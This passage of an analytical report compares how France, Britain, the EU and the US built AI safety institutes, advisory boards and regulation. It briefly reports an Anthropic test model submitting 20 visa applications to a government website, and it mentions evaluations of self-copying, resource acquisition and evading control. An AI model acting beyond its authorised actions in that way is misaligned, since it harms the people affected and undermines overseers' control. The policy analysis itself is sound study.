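Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, a French report from 23 September, warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. The French minister for AI had not commented. The warning seems right for France and Britain, because both had their own plans. France was about to chair the Security Council meeting, and Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The missing US signature does look like opposition, because Kratsios rejected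 global governance two days later.

A second declaration supports this reading. Macron gathered leaders and companies in Paris on 9 November to sign it, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation. The signatories listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) include France, Britain and Japan, none of which had joined the September call at its launch.

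| Government | On the September call's launch list? | At the Security Council, 23 September | Signed the Paris declaration, 9 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Benefits depend on having regulation in place | Yes |
| France | No | Common rules within the UN | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes | Not a member | No |
| United States | No | No pause and no global governance | No |
| China | No | Equal weight on development and *anquan* | No |
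| India | No | Not a member | No |

The Paris declaration is more explicit about the danger than the September call, citing risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", but its demands are weaker. It does not call for mandatory testing before release, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting incidents, instead of setting up a new international institution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration and promised to be able to shut down their models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

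In 21 months, France went from "no evidence" to signing a warning about loss of control. No other government in this group changed its language as much, but words are the easiest sign for a government to give, and the declaration's softer terms also made it easier for the companies to sign. A French budget for research on loss of control, or French support for mandatory testing, would be much better evidence that the government had changed its mind.

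## Advisory boards: who is appointed and what their advice changes

In the autumn of 2023, the British government was taking advice on AI from two researchers who had publicly warned that it could wipe out humanity. The French government's advisers included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had called that fear "preposterously ridiculous". Britain went on to host a summit about safety, and France hosted one whose organiser played down the most extreme risks. The advisers were probably not the main cause of this difference, because both governments had largely chosen their direction before they chose their advisers.

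### Four ways of taking advice

An advisory board is a standing group that officials can consult whenever they like, and its advice is usually private. A commission's only job is to write a public report, so journalists and members of parliament can ask what became of each recommendation. The law that requires a statutory panel also determines what officials can do with its findings. A single adviser usually works for one minister and has influence only as long as that minister listens.

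| Type | Example | Who appoints | What happens to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | The UK Taskforce's external board, 2023 | The government | Mostly private, with no duty to respond |
| Commission | The French AI Commission, 2023–24 | The prime minister | Public, with no duty to act |
| Statutory panel | The EU's Scientific Panel | The European Commission, under the AI Act | An alert can lead to a formal evaluation of a model |
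| Single adviser | Matt Clifford in Britain | The prime minister | Depends on the prime minister |

Only the EU's panel gives advice with a defined legal effect. It can have up to 60 experts, who serve for two years and must be independent of AI companies. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should fall under the rules on systemic risk. For example, if the panel found that a model trained with fairly little computation could plan cyberattacks as well as much larger ones, it would send the Office the facts and its reasons. The European Commission could then investigate the model and apply the systemic-risk rules to it. The Commission could also ignore the alert, but that would be embarrassing if the model later caused harm, whereas a minister can ignore a private board without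 anyone finding out.

A single adviser can warn a leader faster than any panel. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and Keir Starmer's adviser on AI, according to The New York Times, so she could have told the prime minister about an alarming test result the same day. But such an arrangement may end when the prime minister leaves office, as Starmer has since done.

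### The British board

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced the first seven members of its external board in September 2023. Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The French Commission, which began work the same month, had 15 members, including its two chairs. The members of the two groups had very different backgrounds.

| Background | UK board and its chair | French Commission |
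|---|---|---|
| AI research at universities and public institutes | Yoshua Bengio | Isabelle Ryl, Gaël Varoquaux |
| AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) | Paul Christiano | None |
| National security | Matt Collins, Anne Keast-Butler, Alex van Someren | None |
| Companies | None | Joëlle Barral (Google), Nozha Boujemaa (retail), Bernard Charlès (Dassault Systèmes), Luc Julia (Renault), Yann LeCun (Meta), Arthur Mensch (Mistral) |
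| Investment and entrepreneurship | Ian Hogarth (chair), Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Gilles Babinet |
| Economics and law | None | Philippe Aghion (co-chair), Alexandra Bensamoun |
| Other | Helen Stokes-Lampard (medicine) | Anne Bouverot (co-chair, higher education and telecoms), Cédric O (former digital minister), Franca Salis-Madinier (trade union), Martin Tisné (philanthropy) |

Three people on the British side had warned about extinction or something close to it. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement about extinction that Sunak later repeated. Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people. Hogarth had argued in an April 2023 Financial Times essay for slowing the race to build what he called "God-like AI". The security officials, including Keast-Butler, who ran the intelligence agency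 GCHQ, had taken no such public position. Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, was included because she could see how chatbots were affecting diagnosis.

The board did not publish a report, so its influence is hard to trace except by comparing what its members wanted with what the government did. To assess risks before the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce hired ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources. The UK institute still runs tests of this kind. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, Hogarth recalled that countries at Bletchley had agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk. The British government chose Bengio to lead it.

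But Bengio had also signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and Hogarth's essay had argued for slowing development down. The government did not impose a pause, slow development down or require companies to get a licence. It followed its advisers' advice on what to study but not their more drastic proposals, which would have meant confronting the AI companies.

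### The French Commission

The French government asked its AI Commission to help the country become a world leader in the technology. The members met weekly, held about 600 hearings and consulted nearly 7,000 people through an app. Their report, *AI* (2024), makes 25 recommendations that would cost a total of €27 billion over five years.

The chapter on whether people should be afraid of AI begins with "No" and then calls for vigilance. "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity," the Commission wrote. It called an existential threat a hypothetical prospect that "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach". It still wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems in order to anticipate new risks. In another chapter, the Commission predicts that machines will overtake humans in more and more areas. The bad future it describes has information bubbles, displaced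 workers and a few dominant companies, but people do not lose control of AI systems.

Critics in France complained that the Commission had ignored experts' warnings. Its report does describe the extinction statement of 2023, but it says that 60 people signed, when more than 350 had signed by the time the statement came out, and a footnote wrongly cites the letter calling for a pause as the source. More seriously, the Commission did not answer the warning. It said that today's systems would not end humanity, but Bengio and the other signatories were worried about what future systems might do.

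The Commission's best defence is that a government has limited money and attention, and that present harms are certain while extinction is not. Bouverot made a version of this argument two weeks after the report came out, at a hearing of OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), OPECST's official record of the hearing, reports her saying that France had noticed the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. That is a good reason to deal with risks early, but it applies to extreme risks too.

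One of the Commission's reassurances is now out of date. In early 2024, it wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. It cited a study by the American research organisation RAND, but that evidence was about the models of the time. By November 2025, three leading developers had added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody make such a weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

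The French Commission's priorities are clearer in its proposed budget than in its chapter on fear. It wanted €7.7 billion for a European chip industry and €5.5 billion for digital public services, but only €15 million for evaluating AI systems, or €3 million a year. The UK institute spends more than 20 times that annual amount. When Bouverot presented the Commission's seven most important recommendations to parliament, evaluation was not among them.

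### What became of the French recommendations

The Commission's most ambitious proposal was a World AI Organization, to be founded at the summit in Paris. It would have set binding standards for AI systems, with half its representatives from states and the rest from research, companies, civil society and local authorities. The Commission thought that governments could not do this alone because companies did so much of the research, and that a body without states would be ineffective. The summit produced no such organisation.

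Several of the Commission's more modest proposals had more success. It had suggested a public-interest AI fund of €500 million a year. The Paris summit launched a foundation called Current AI with an initial $400 million, chaired by Commission member Martin Tisné. The Commission had also proposed that the summit cover AI for the common good, open innovation, work, and safety, and most of these subjects appeared on the programme in some form.

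The Commission's influence on France's safety institute is less certain. The Commission argued against putting one authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", in charge of applying the EU's AI Act in France, because every sector's regulator would need to learn about AI. INESIA, the safety institute the government created ten months later, fits that preference because it coordinates existing bodies. But the Commission was writing about who should enforce a law, and the government may have chosen this structure to save money.

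Some of the other measures would probably have happened anyway. The government was already inviting bids for university centres specialising in AI when the Commission published its report, which mentions them and calls for more training. President Macron announced €400 million for nine such centres in May 2024. The Commission also wanted €5 billion a year in new public investment, which was far more money for a policy that France already had. Aghion told parliament that France had committed about €3 billion over eight years under the existing strategy.

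### The panel behind the International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, but 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD appointed the expert panel that advises on it (Bengio, 2025, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA*). The larger team of writers and advisers includes people whom no government nominated. According to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, the team has 96 experts in all, and the UN's climate panel inspired the project.

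Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. The AI panel, by contrast, gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, and Bengio has final responsibility for the report's text. The report is therefore faster to produce and harder for governments to weaken, but easier for them to disregard. Bengio's team published the first full edition less than two weeks before the Paris summit, partly to inform the discussions there. Although France had appointed a member of the panel, its envoy still said there was no evidence of a risk of losing control of AI.

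The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) included both Paul Christiano from the British board and Gaël Varoquaux from the French Commission, which also makes it harder to divide experts into two camps. Varoquaux's name is on one report that calls existential risk hypothetical and another that treats loss of control as a serious scientific question. He need not have changed his mind between them, because the French government had asked how France could succeed in AI, while Bengio's team was asking what could go wrong.

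### Does membership set policy?

The choice of advisory board members can determine policy only if different boards' members hold different views, their advice reflects those views, and governments act on it.

Most of the people in the table had no well-known position on extinction, though those at the extremes held distinct views. Bengio and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for the same research, disagree almost completely about the danger. Three of the seven members of the British board were also senior government officials, so they can hardly have brought in an outside view. The French report represents "a majority consensus" and does not show what each member thought.

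The evidence that advice reflects members' views is mixed. The French Commission's conclusion was close to LeCun's, but four OPECST members from different political groups reached a similar one eight months later, in a report on AI that Parliament had requested. One of them, Senator Corinne Narassiguin, described AI that surpasses human abilities as an uncertain and distant hypothesis, according to OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). Replacing the whole Commission might therefore have made little difference. The two reports are not fully independent, though, since Narassiguin cited LeCun. She also said that people who fear existential risk often favour merging humans with machines, as Elon Musk does, but this does not describe Bengio or Christiano well.

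One American board is evidence that advice depends more on what a board is asked than on who its members are. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. But the department asked about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, and the framework it developed with the board that November set out voluntary precautions for those systems. The board had little time to do more before the Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

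France and Britain both took up their advisers' proposals when these cost little or matched what the government already favoured. Neither adopted the proposal that would have restricted companies most, which in Britain was a slowdown and in France was an international body with binding standards.

The main objection to this argument is that governments appoint people who already agree with them. The dates support this in Britain, where Rishi Sunak met the heads of the three leading AI companies in May 2023 and announced the Bletchley summit in June, but did not have a board until September. The French government wrote its goal of leading the AI revolution into the Commission's instructions. The clearest example is the American president's science council, which is unlikely to recommend a pause in AI development. Donald Trump re-established it in January 2025. Its co-chairs were two of his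 own advisers, Michael Kratsios and the investor David Sacks, and most of the members he named in March 2026 were technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Membership still matters despite this objection. Sunak wanted expert advice on safety but could not have designed a test for self-copying models, and a board without an alignment researcher might not have suggested one. Members can also gain influence through later jobs. Bouverot went from the Commission to organising the Paris summit, Bengio from the board to leading the international report, and Christiano from the board to a senior post at the American institute. Board appointments seem to matter more for the work governments later ask members to do than for the advice members give on the board.

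### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that advisers' beliefs determine policy. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, and chaired ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. In 2023 he was one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit as well as vice-chair of the Taskforce's board. That June he told an interviewer that within two years AI could create threats that would "kill many humans, not all humans". (He later said that the headlines had exaggerated his point.)

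In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Clifford to write a plan for using AI to grow the economy. His AI Opportunities Action Plan contained 50 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them in January 2025. Clifford then served as Prime Minister Keir Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities for about six months.

Clifford's two jobs suggest that an adviser's beliefs do not set policy. One job helped to produce a summit on catastrophic risks, and the other a plan for building data centres and spreading AI through public services. The results probably differed because two governments asked him different questions. He might have changed his mind in between, but the plan also recommended continuing to support and expand the safety institute, so he evidently still cared about safety.

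The government accepted all 50 recommendations, but this may not show that the advice influenced it. Labour chose both the subject and the author, who had spent his career helping people start technology companies, so it may only have picked someone who would recommend what it already wanted. If ministers had accepted a recommendation they disliked, that would be stronger evidence of influence.

The choice of author still matters, but only within the limits the government sets when it decides what to ask. If it had asked Bengio to write the plan, he would probably have attached more safety conditions to growth, and ministers would have had to accept them or publicly reject them.

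### Industry capture

Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The French Commission is easy to accuse of capture because six of its 15 members worked for companies. One member, Arthur Mensch, ran Mistral, France's leading AI developer, and another, Cédric O, the former digital minister, advised it. The Commission recommended a €10 billion fund to invest in AI and the use of AI by French companies, a tax credit for renting computing power, and support for open AI systems. Mistral stood to gain from all three. Meta, LeCun's employer, also published its models openly at the time, so the last recommendation suited it too.

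The Commission replied that its members served in a personal capacity and worked independently of the government. The members included a trade unionist, and they asked for tougher action against companies that dominate the market, including Google, where Barral worked. A board captured by Google would hardly have recommended that, but a French rival would want tougher competition policy against American companies. The report looks more like the work of a commission that equated the national interest with the success of French companies than that of a captured one. That view of the national interest is close to what the government had asked for.

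A more general defence is that a government needs people who understand the technology, and most such people have worked for AI companies. This is a good argument for having Mensch on the Commission, but it does not explain why the Commission had no one from national security or AI safety, since Britain showed that such people were available.

Britain also had conflicts of interest. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, and sold his stake after he joined. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion, so he gave up a large potential gain by selling. Clifford's position was more awkward, because a growth plan for AI could benefit the start-ups in which Entrepreneur First had invested. The usual remedies are to declare such interests, sell them or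 stay out of the decision. The Frontier AI Taskforce said its department's rules on conflicts of interest covered all its appointments.

### Influence of people worried about extinction

Other critics of the British Taskforce complained of the opposite, that a small group of people preoccupied with extinction had gained too much influence. They had some evidence. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first partners included ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The Taskforce was also talking to Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit. Open Philanthropy had funded all three, and some of the Taskforce's researchers came from Redwood and the Center. Christiano also had a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded the research centre that ARC Evals was part of.

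The best reply is that the Taskforce also brought in the Collective Intelligence Project, to design tests of AI's effects on society, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work for Trail of Bits, later became one of the most prominent critics of the institute's turn towards defence. The board had more security officials than people who had warned about extinction, and much of the institute's testing since has been on cyberattacks and weapons. In 2023 few people outside the AI companies knew how to test whether a model could evade control, and those who did tended to be worried about it. A government that excluded them for their beliefs would have had to rely on the companies.

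Influence is a problem if it shuts out other views or goes undisclosed. The critics' case is stronger on bias, since neither of the board's two AI researchers was known mainly for work on discrimination. But ministers, not the board, officially dropped bias from the institute's work in 2025.

In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture regulation by frightening people, because strict rules would keep out smaller competitors and open models. LeCun had a commercial interest too, since his employer, Meta, was the largest company giving its models away. Commercial motives on either side do not settle whether the danger is real. But the regulatory capture that LeCun's theory predicts has not happened in Britain, which still doesn't require a licence to build or release a frontier model. If the three executives wanted Sunak to protect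 them with a licensing system, they failed.

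## Competitiveness and sovereignty as limits on safety policy

Competitiveness is a country's ability to attract AI investment and build successful AI firms. Sovereignty is its ability to build or run important AI systems without depending on foreign firms or states. Politicians tend to promise both, but a policy can help one and hurt the other. If an American company built a large data centre near Manchester, Britain would gain investment and jobs, but British hospitals that moved their software there would depend on decisions made by the company and the US government. If the British government paid for a British model that had no other customers, the country would depend a little less on foreign firms but would not become more competitive.

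British companies saw the difference between competitiveness and sovereignty in June 2026, when a US order blocking foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). In the New Statesman, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) warned that British companies building on American models would fall behind if such blocks became frequent. A thriving AI sector would not have protected Britain, because companies that had built more on Claude had more to lose.

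### Do safety rules cost a country its place in AI?

The economic case against strict safety rules depends on four claims:

1. The rules raise the cost of building or selling AI.
2. The costs fall more heavily on a country's own firms than on foreign rivals.
3. Investors respond by putting their money elsewhere.
4. A country that falls behind cannot catch up.

Estimates of the cost of AI rules vary widely. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, calculated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels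 think tank that produced the cost estimates the Center used, replied that the Center had applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI spending in general. These forecasts all predate ChatGPT, and none covers frontier models.

Delay probably harms a frontier developer more than paperwork does. American companies evidently thought so in May 2026, when a draft of President Trump's order on models with advanced cyber abilities gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before its release to other partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The AI Security Institute has found that the best open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A 90-day wait would use up 43% to 75% of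 that lead, and a 30-day wait 14% to 25%. The real loss would be smaller, because a company can submit a model before it is ready to launch and work on the next one during the review.

The claim about domestic firms holds for some rules but not others. The AI Act applies to every developer that sells in the EU, so American and European companies have the same legal duties. But fixed costs such as lawyers' fees weigh more on small firms. The best precedent is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to its rivals. The strictest duties for general-purpose models, however, apply mainly to models above a very high threshold of computing power, and most developers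 of such models are American or Chinese.

Some evidence suggests that investors react to regulation. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States, and found that the GDPR reduced the weekly number of deals in the EU by 17.6%. But this was a short-run effect of a law that applied to almost every company with a website. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad. The AI Act can hardly explain these moves, because it did not yet exist. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment there at $4.5 billion in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States. Light regulation is clearly not enough to attract investment, although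 this doesn't prove that strict regulation is harmless.

The last claim matters most, because a country that could catch up later would lose only a few years' profits by being careful. Leading companies use revenue from their current models to buy chips for future ones, and five American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But the open-weight models that the UK institute tested were Chinese, and they had narrowed a gap that had been between six and ten months in 2025, despite American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China has far more engineers and money than Italy or Canada, so its success is only weak evidence that a smaller country could do the same.

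Governments have used the cost argument both against broad duties that apply to thousands of small firms and against requirements to test a handful of frontier models, but it is much stronger against the broad duties.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly removed the binding rules that the EU AI Office now enforces. Negotiators had been moving towards stricter requirements for more powerful models when the three governments circulated a joint paper. The paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to the Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the proposal included no sanctions at first.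 All three countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, less than three weeks earlier.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the U-turn to pressure from domestic AI companies, which had good reason to apply it. Mistral was about seven months old and had raised €105 million, far less than the billions Microsoft had promised OpenAI. A duty to document and test every model would have taken a much larger share of Mistral's money than of OpenAI's. Cédric O, the former minister who advised Mistral, spoke publicly against the rules. Germany had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no company of similar standing, so lobbying by national champions can't be the whole explanation. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the three governments also objected, in their paper, to introducing untested norms. That was a reasonable worry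 in 2023, when hardly anybody knew how to test such models.

The Commission offered a weaker compromise, and the final deal in December kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The three governments won some concessions. A code of practice supplies the detail, as they had wanted, though it is now backed by fines. Developers of open models without systemic risk, such as Mistral's at the time, also have to produce fewer documents.

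Supporters of the French position had argued that Europe needed AI companies of its own. In February 2024, a few weeks after the member states approved the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would distribute its models and invest €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had ended in a deal with a large American company. The partnership made Mistral, and through it France, more competitive, but it did much less for sovereignty.

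### France's €109 billion

On 9 February 2025, the eve of the Paris summit, President Macron announced pledges of €109 billion in private investment in AI in France, to be spent over several years. He compared this to Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, which is about the same size relative to population. Much of the money was for data centres, and the largest pledges came from abroad, with the United Arab Emirates promising €30 billion to €50 billion and the Canadian investment company Brookfield €20 billion.

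At the summit, Macron said that Europe would simplify its rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Ursula von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure across the EU, and companies said they would add €150 billion over five years.

A tougher French safety institute seems unlikely to have put this investment at risk. Companies that build data centres want land, planning permission and plenty of electricity, and France can supply the electricity from its nuclear power stations. The AI Act regulates models and the systems built on them, not the data centres where they run. The investors also made their pledges six months after the Act entered into force, so strict European rules had not deterred them. Simpler rules mattered more to firms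 that develop or use AI, and perhaps to American officials who disliked European regulation.

The economy ministry probably helps run INESIA partly because of the government's economic aims. Those aims may not explain why INESIA has no powers over developers, since the AI Act reserves such powers for the Commission.

### Britain's growth plan and the Anthropic agreement

The British government published Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. The plan proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, zones where data centres could get planning permission and power more quickly, and a government unit that would help build strong AI companies in Britain. The government said on the same day that three technology companies had committed £14 billion and would create 13,250 jobs.

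A month later the new Sovereign AI unit signed its agreement with Anthropic. They agreed to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research, and the UK government hoped to sign similar agreements with other leading companies. An American company was an odd first partner for a unit named after sovereignty. The agreement could make British public services better and more productive, but a tax office or hospital that came to rely on Claude would be exposed to the next American export order. Despite its name, the unit seems to have been pursuing competitiveness.

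The government announced the agreement in the same press release as the institute's renaming. Ministers said the renaming would raise public confidence in AI and so encourage its use. There is little sign that the institute went easy on a company the government was courting, though that was an obvious fear. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, a finding a company would be unlikely to want a government to announce.

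Growth may have had more influence on the law. Labour has not acted on its 2024 promise to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Ministers may have wanted to attract American companies, to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration, or to learn more before legislating. The first two reasons are at least partly economic, since a quarrel could have led to tariffs. If the third was the main reason, the AI incidents of summer 2026 would probably have made the government more willing to legislate, but so far only its language has changed.

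### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026 as the first set of amendments to the AI Act. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Most of these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

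Competitiveness was one motive. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the aims as simplifying the Act, reducing the regulatory burden and addressing implementation problems. FEDIL, which represents industry in Luxembourg, gives a more practical reason, which is that the technical standards, guidelines and national authorities had to be ready before enforcement began. That reason is also economic, because a company pays more to comply with a rule when the standard for it hasn't been published.

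The Omnibus weakened only parts of the Act. The Commission could still enforce the duties for general-purpose models from August 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) notes that the AI Office gained significantly more supervisory power, and legislators added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warned companies against treating the amendments as a general pause.

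This pattern fits the economic explanation quite well. Thousands of European companies build or use high-risk systems, while the duties for systemic risk fall on a few developers, most of them foreign. A legislator trying to help European business would relax the duties for high-risk systems and leave those for systemic risk unchanged. But the difference could also be due to which rules were ready to apply, because the code of practice for general-purpose models was finished in July 2025, when many of the standards for high-risk systems were still missing. In either case, the delay has weakened protection against biased recruitment software far more than protection against loss of control.

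### The American policy of dominance

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, went further and called for "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" to be adopted worldwide. When other countries depend on American chips and models, the United States gains revenue and influence over them, so if the policy succeeds, they lose some sovereignty.

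The administration's methods changed considerably in 2026, after models appeared that could find and exploit security flaws. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Trump backed away from the order on cyber reviews in May because of concerns about regulation, but signed the version with the shorter review period on 2 June. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed ten days later. By July the government was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government was approving releases.

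In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies that they had to report and fix security incidents. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules. It commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover cyberattacks, biological threats and "model control and accountability", and it has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

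The administration kept its aim of AI dominance through 2026 but gave up the belief that government should leave AI companies alone. The June order, as published by the White House, still refers to "global AI dominance" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". But officials have intervened in particular releases more forcefully than most regulators would. The worldwide shutdown of two models probably cost Anthropic more than a routine testing requirement would have. The administration evidently accepts high costs for American companies when it sees an immediate threat to national security. It objects to standing legal duties, which would also bind the government to a procedure and let companies challenge its decisions in court.

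### Safety expertise as an asset

Economic interest can also be a reason to build up a safety institute. After the UK institute tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that "many other countries" were extremely interested in learning from its work. She said Britain would work with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada, to influence a technology that the United States and China dominate. These countries cannot easily build a comparable model, but they need to know what Mythos could do to their banks and power grids. A government with good testers has expertise to offer both them and the United States.

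Britain has a fair claim to lead the field. Its institute was the first of its kind, and Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect. Wählisch reports that Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host Germany's new institute, which suggests they don't think safety work drives business away.

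Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, make a larger commercial case for AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems work safely and as promised. They say the British industry supports 12,500 jobs, adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. They want the institute to help set requirements for British firms that would test AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may not want to rely on foreign testers.

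The jobs estimate dates from 2024, when the institute was about a year old, so the institute can't have created most of those jobs. Growth of about twentyfold by 2030 is closer to an ambition than a forecast. Helping an industry would give the institute a new conflict of interest, because it would be setting requirements for firms whose success was also part of its job.

The UK institute's main weakness is that others control its access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic's failure to share Mythos 5.1 may therefore not have been entirely its own decision, since the company had said it was coordinating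 with the US government to widen access. If so, a British law compelling access would have forced Anthropic to choose between the British government and the American one, which can shut down its business.

The US administration reversed its request about 17 days after it became public, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report by The Telegraph. Neither side has explained why. American officials may have decided that British tests were useful to them, which would support the idea that safety expertise is an asset. They may also have finished their own reviews. The British institute can test open-weight models such as DeepSeek's without permission, but these are some months behind the models that worry governments most.

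### What economic interest shapes

Economic interest seems to affect an institute's legal powers more than any other part of its mandate. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules but accepted that somebody should study the risks. Trump's order supports government testing but rules out licensing. The German industry association Bitkom wants a capable national institute that does not regulate. Testing is a small burden on companies and may help them find flaws, whereas a regulator can delay a product. The EU is the exception, since it kept and extended the AI Office's powers while its leaders were talking about competitiveness. But it also has the fewest frontier companies to lose, so its example does not show that economic interests have little influence where more is at stake.

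Governments can easily rename their AI safety institutes, and have done so partly to please business. The British government linked "security" to growth, and the American one put "innovation" in its centre's title.

The effect on scope is less consistent. Economic interest has added tasks, such as the US centre's work on foreign competition, more clearly than it has ended research on AI's dangers. The Digital Omnibus postponed protections against discrimination by AI systems, but only partly for economic reasons. Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's work had more to do with security and perhaps with American politics. None of the governments discussed here stopped studying AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons to help its companies, and Britain expanded its research on loss of control in the same year that it adopted a plan for growth. A government that wants to sell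 AI to hospitals and banks also has reason to find out whether it is dangerous.

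## What the summit hosts put on the agenda, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

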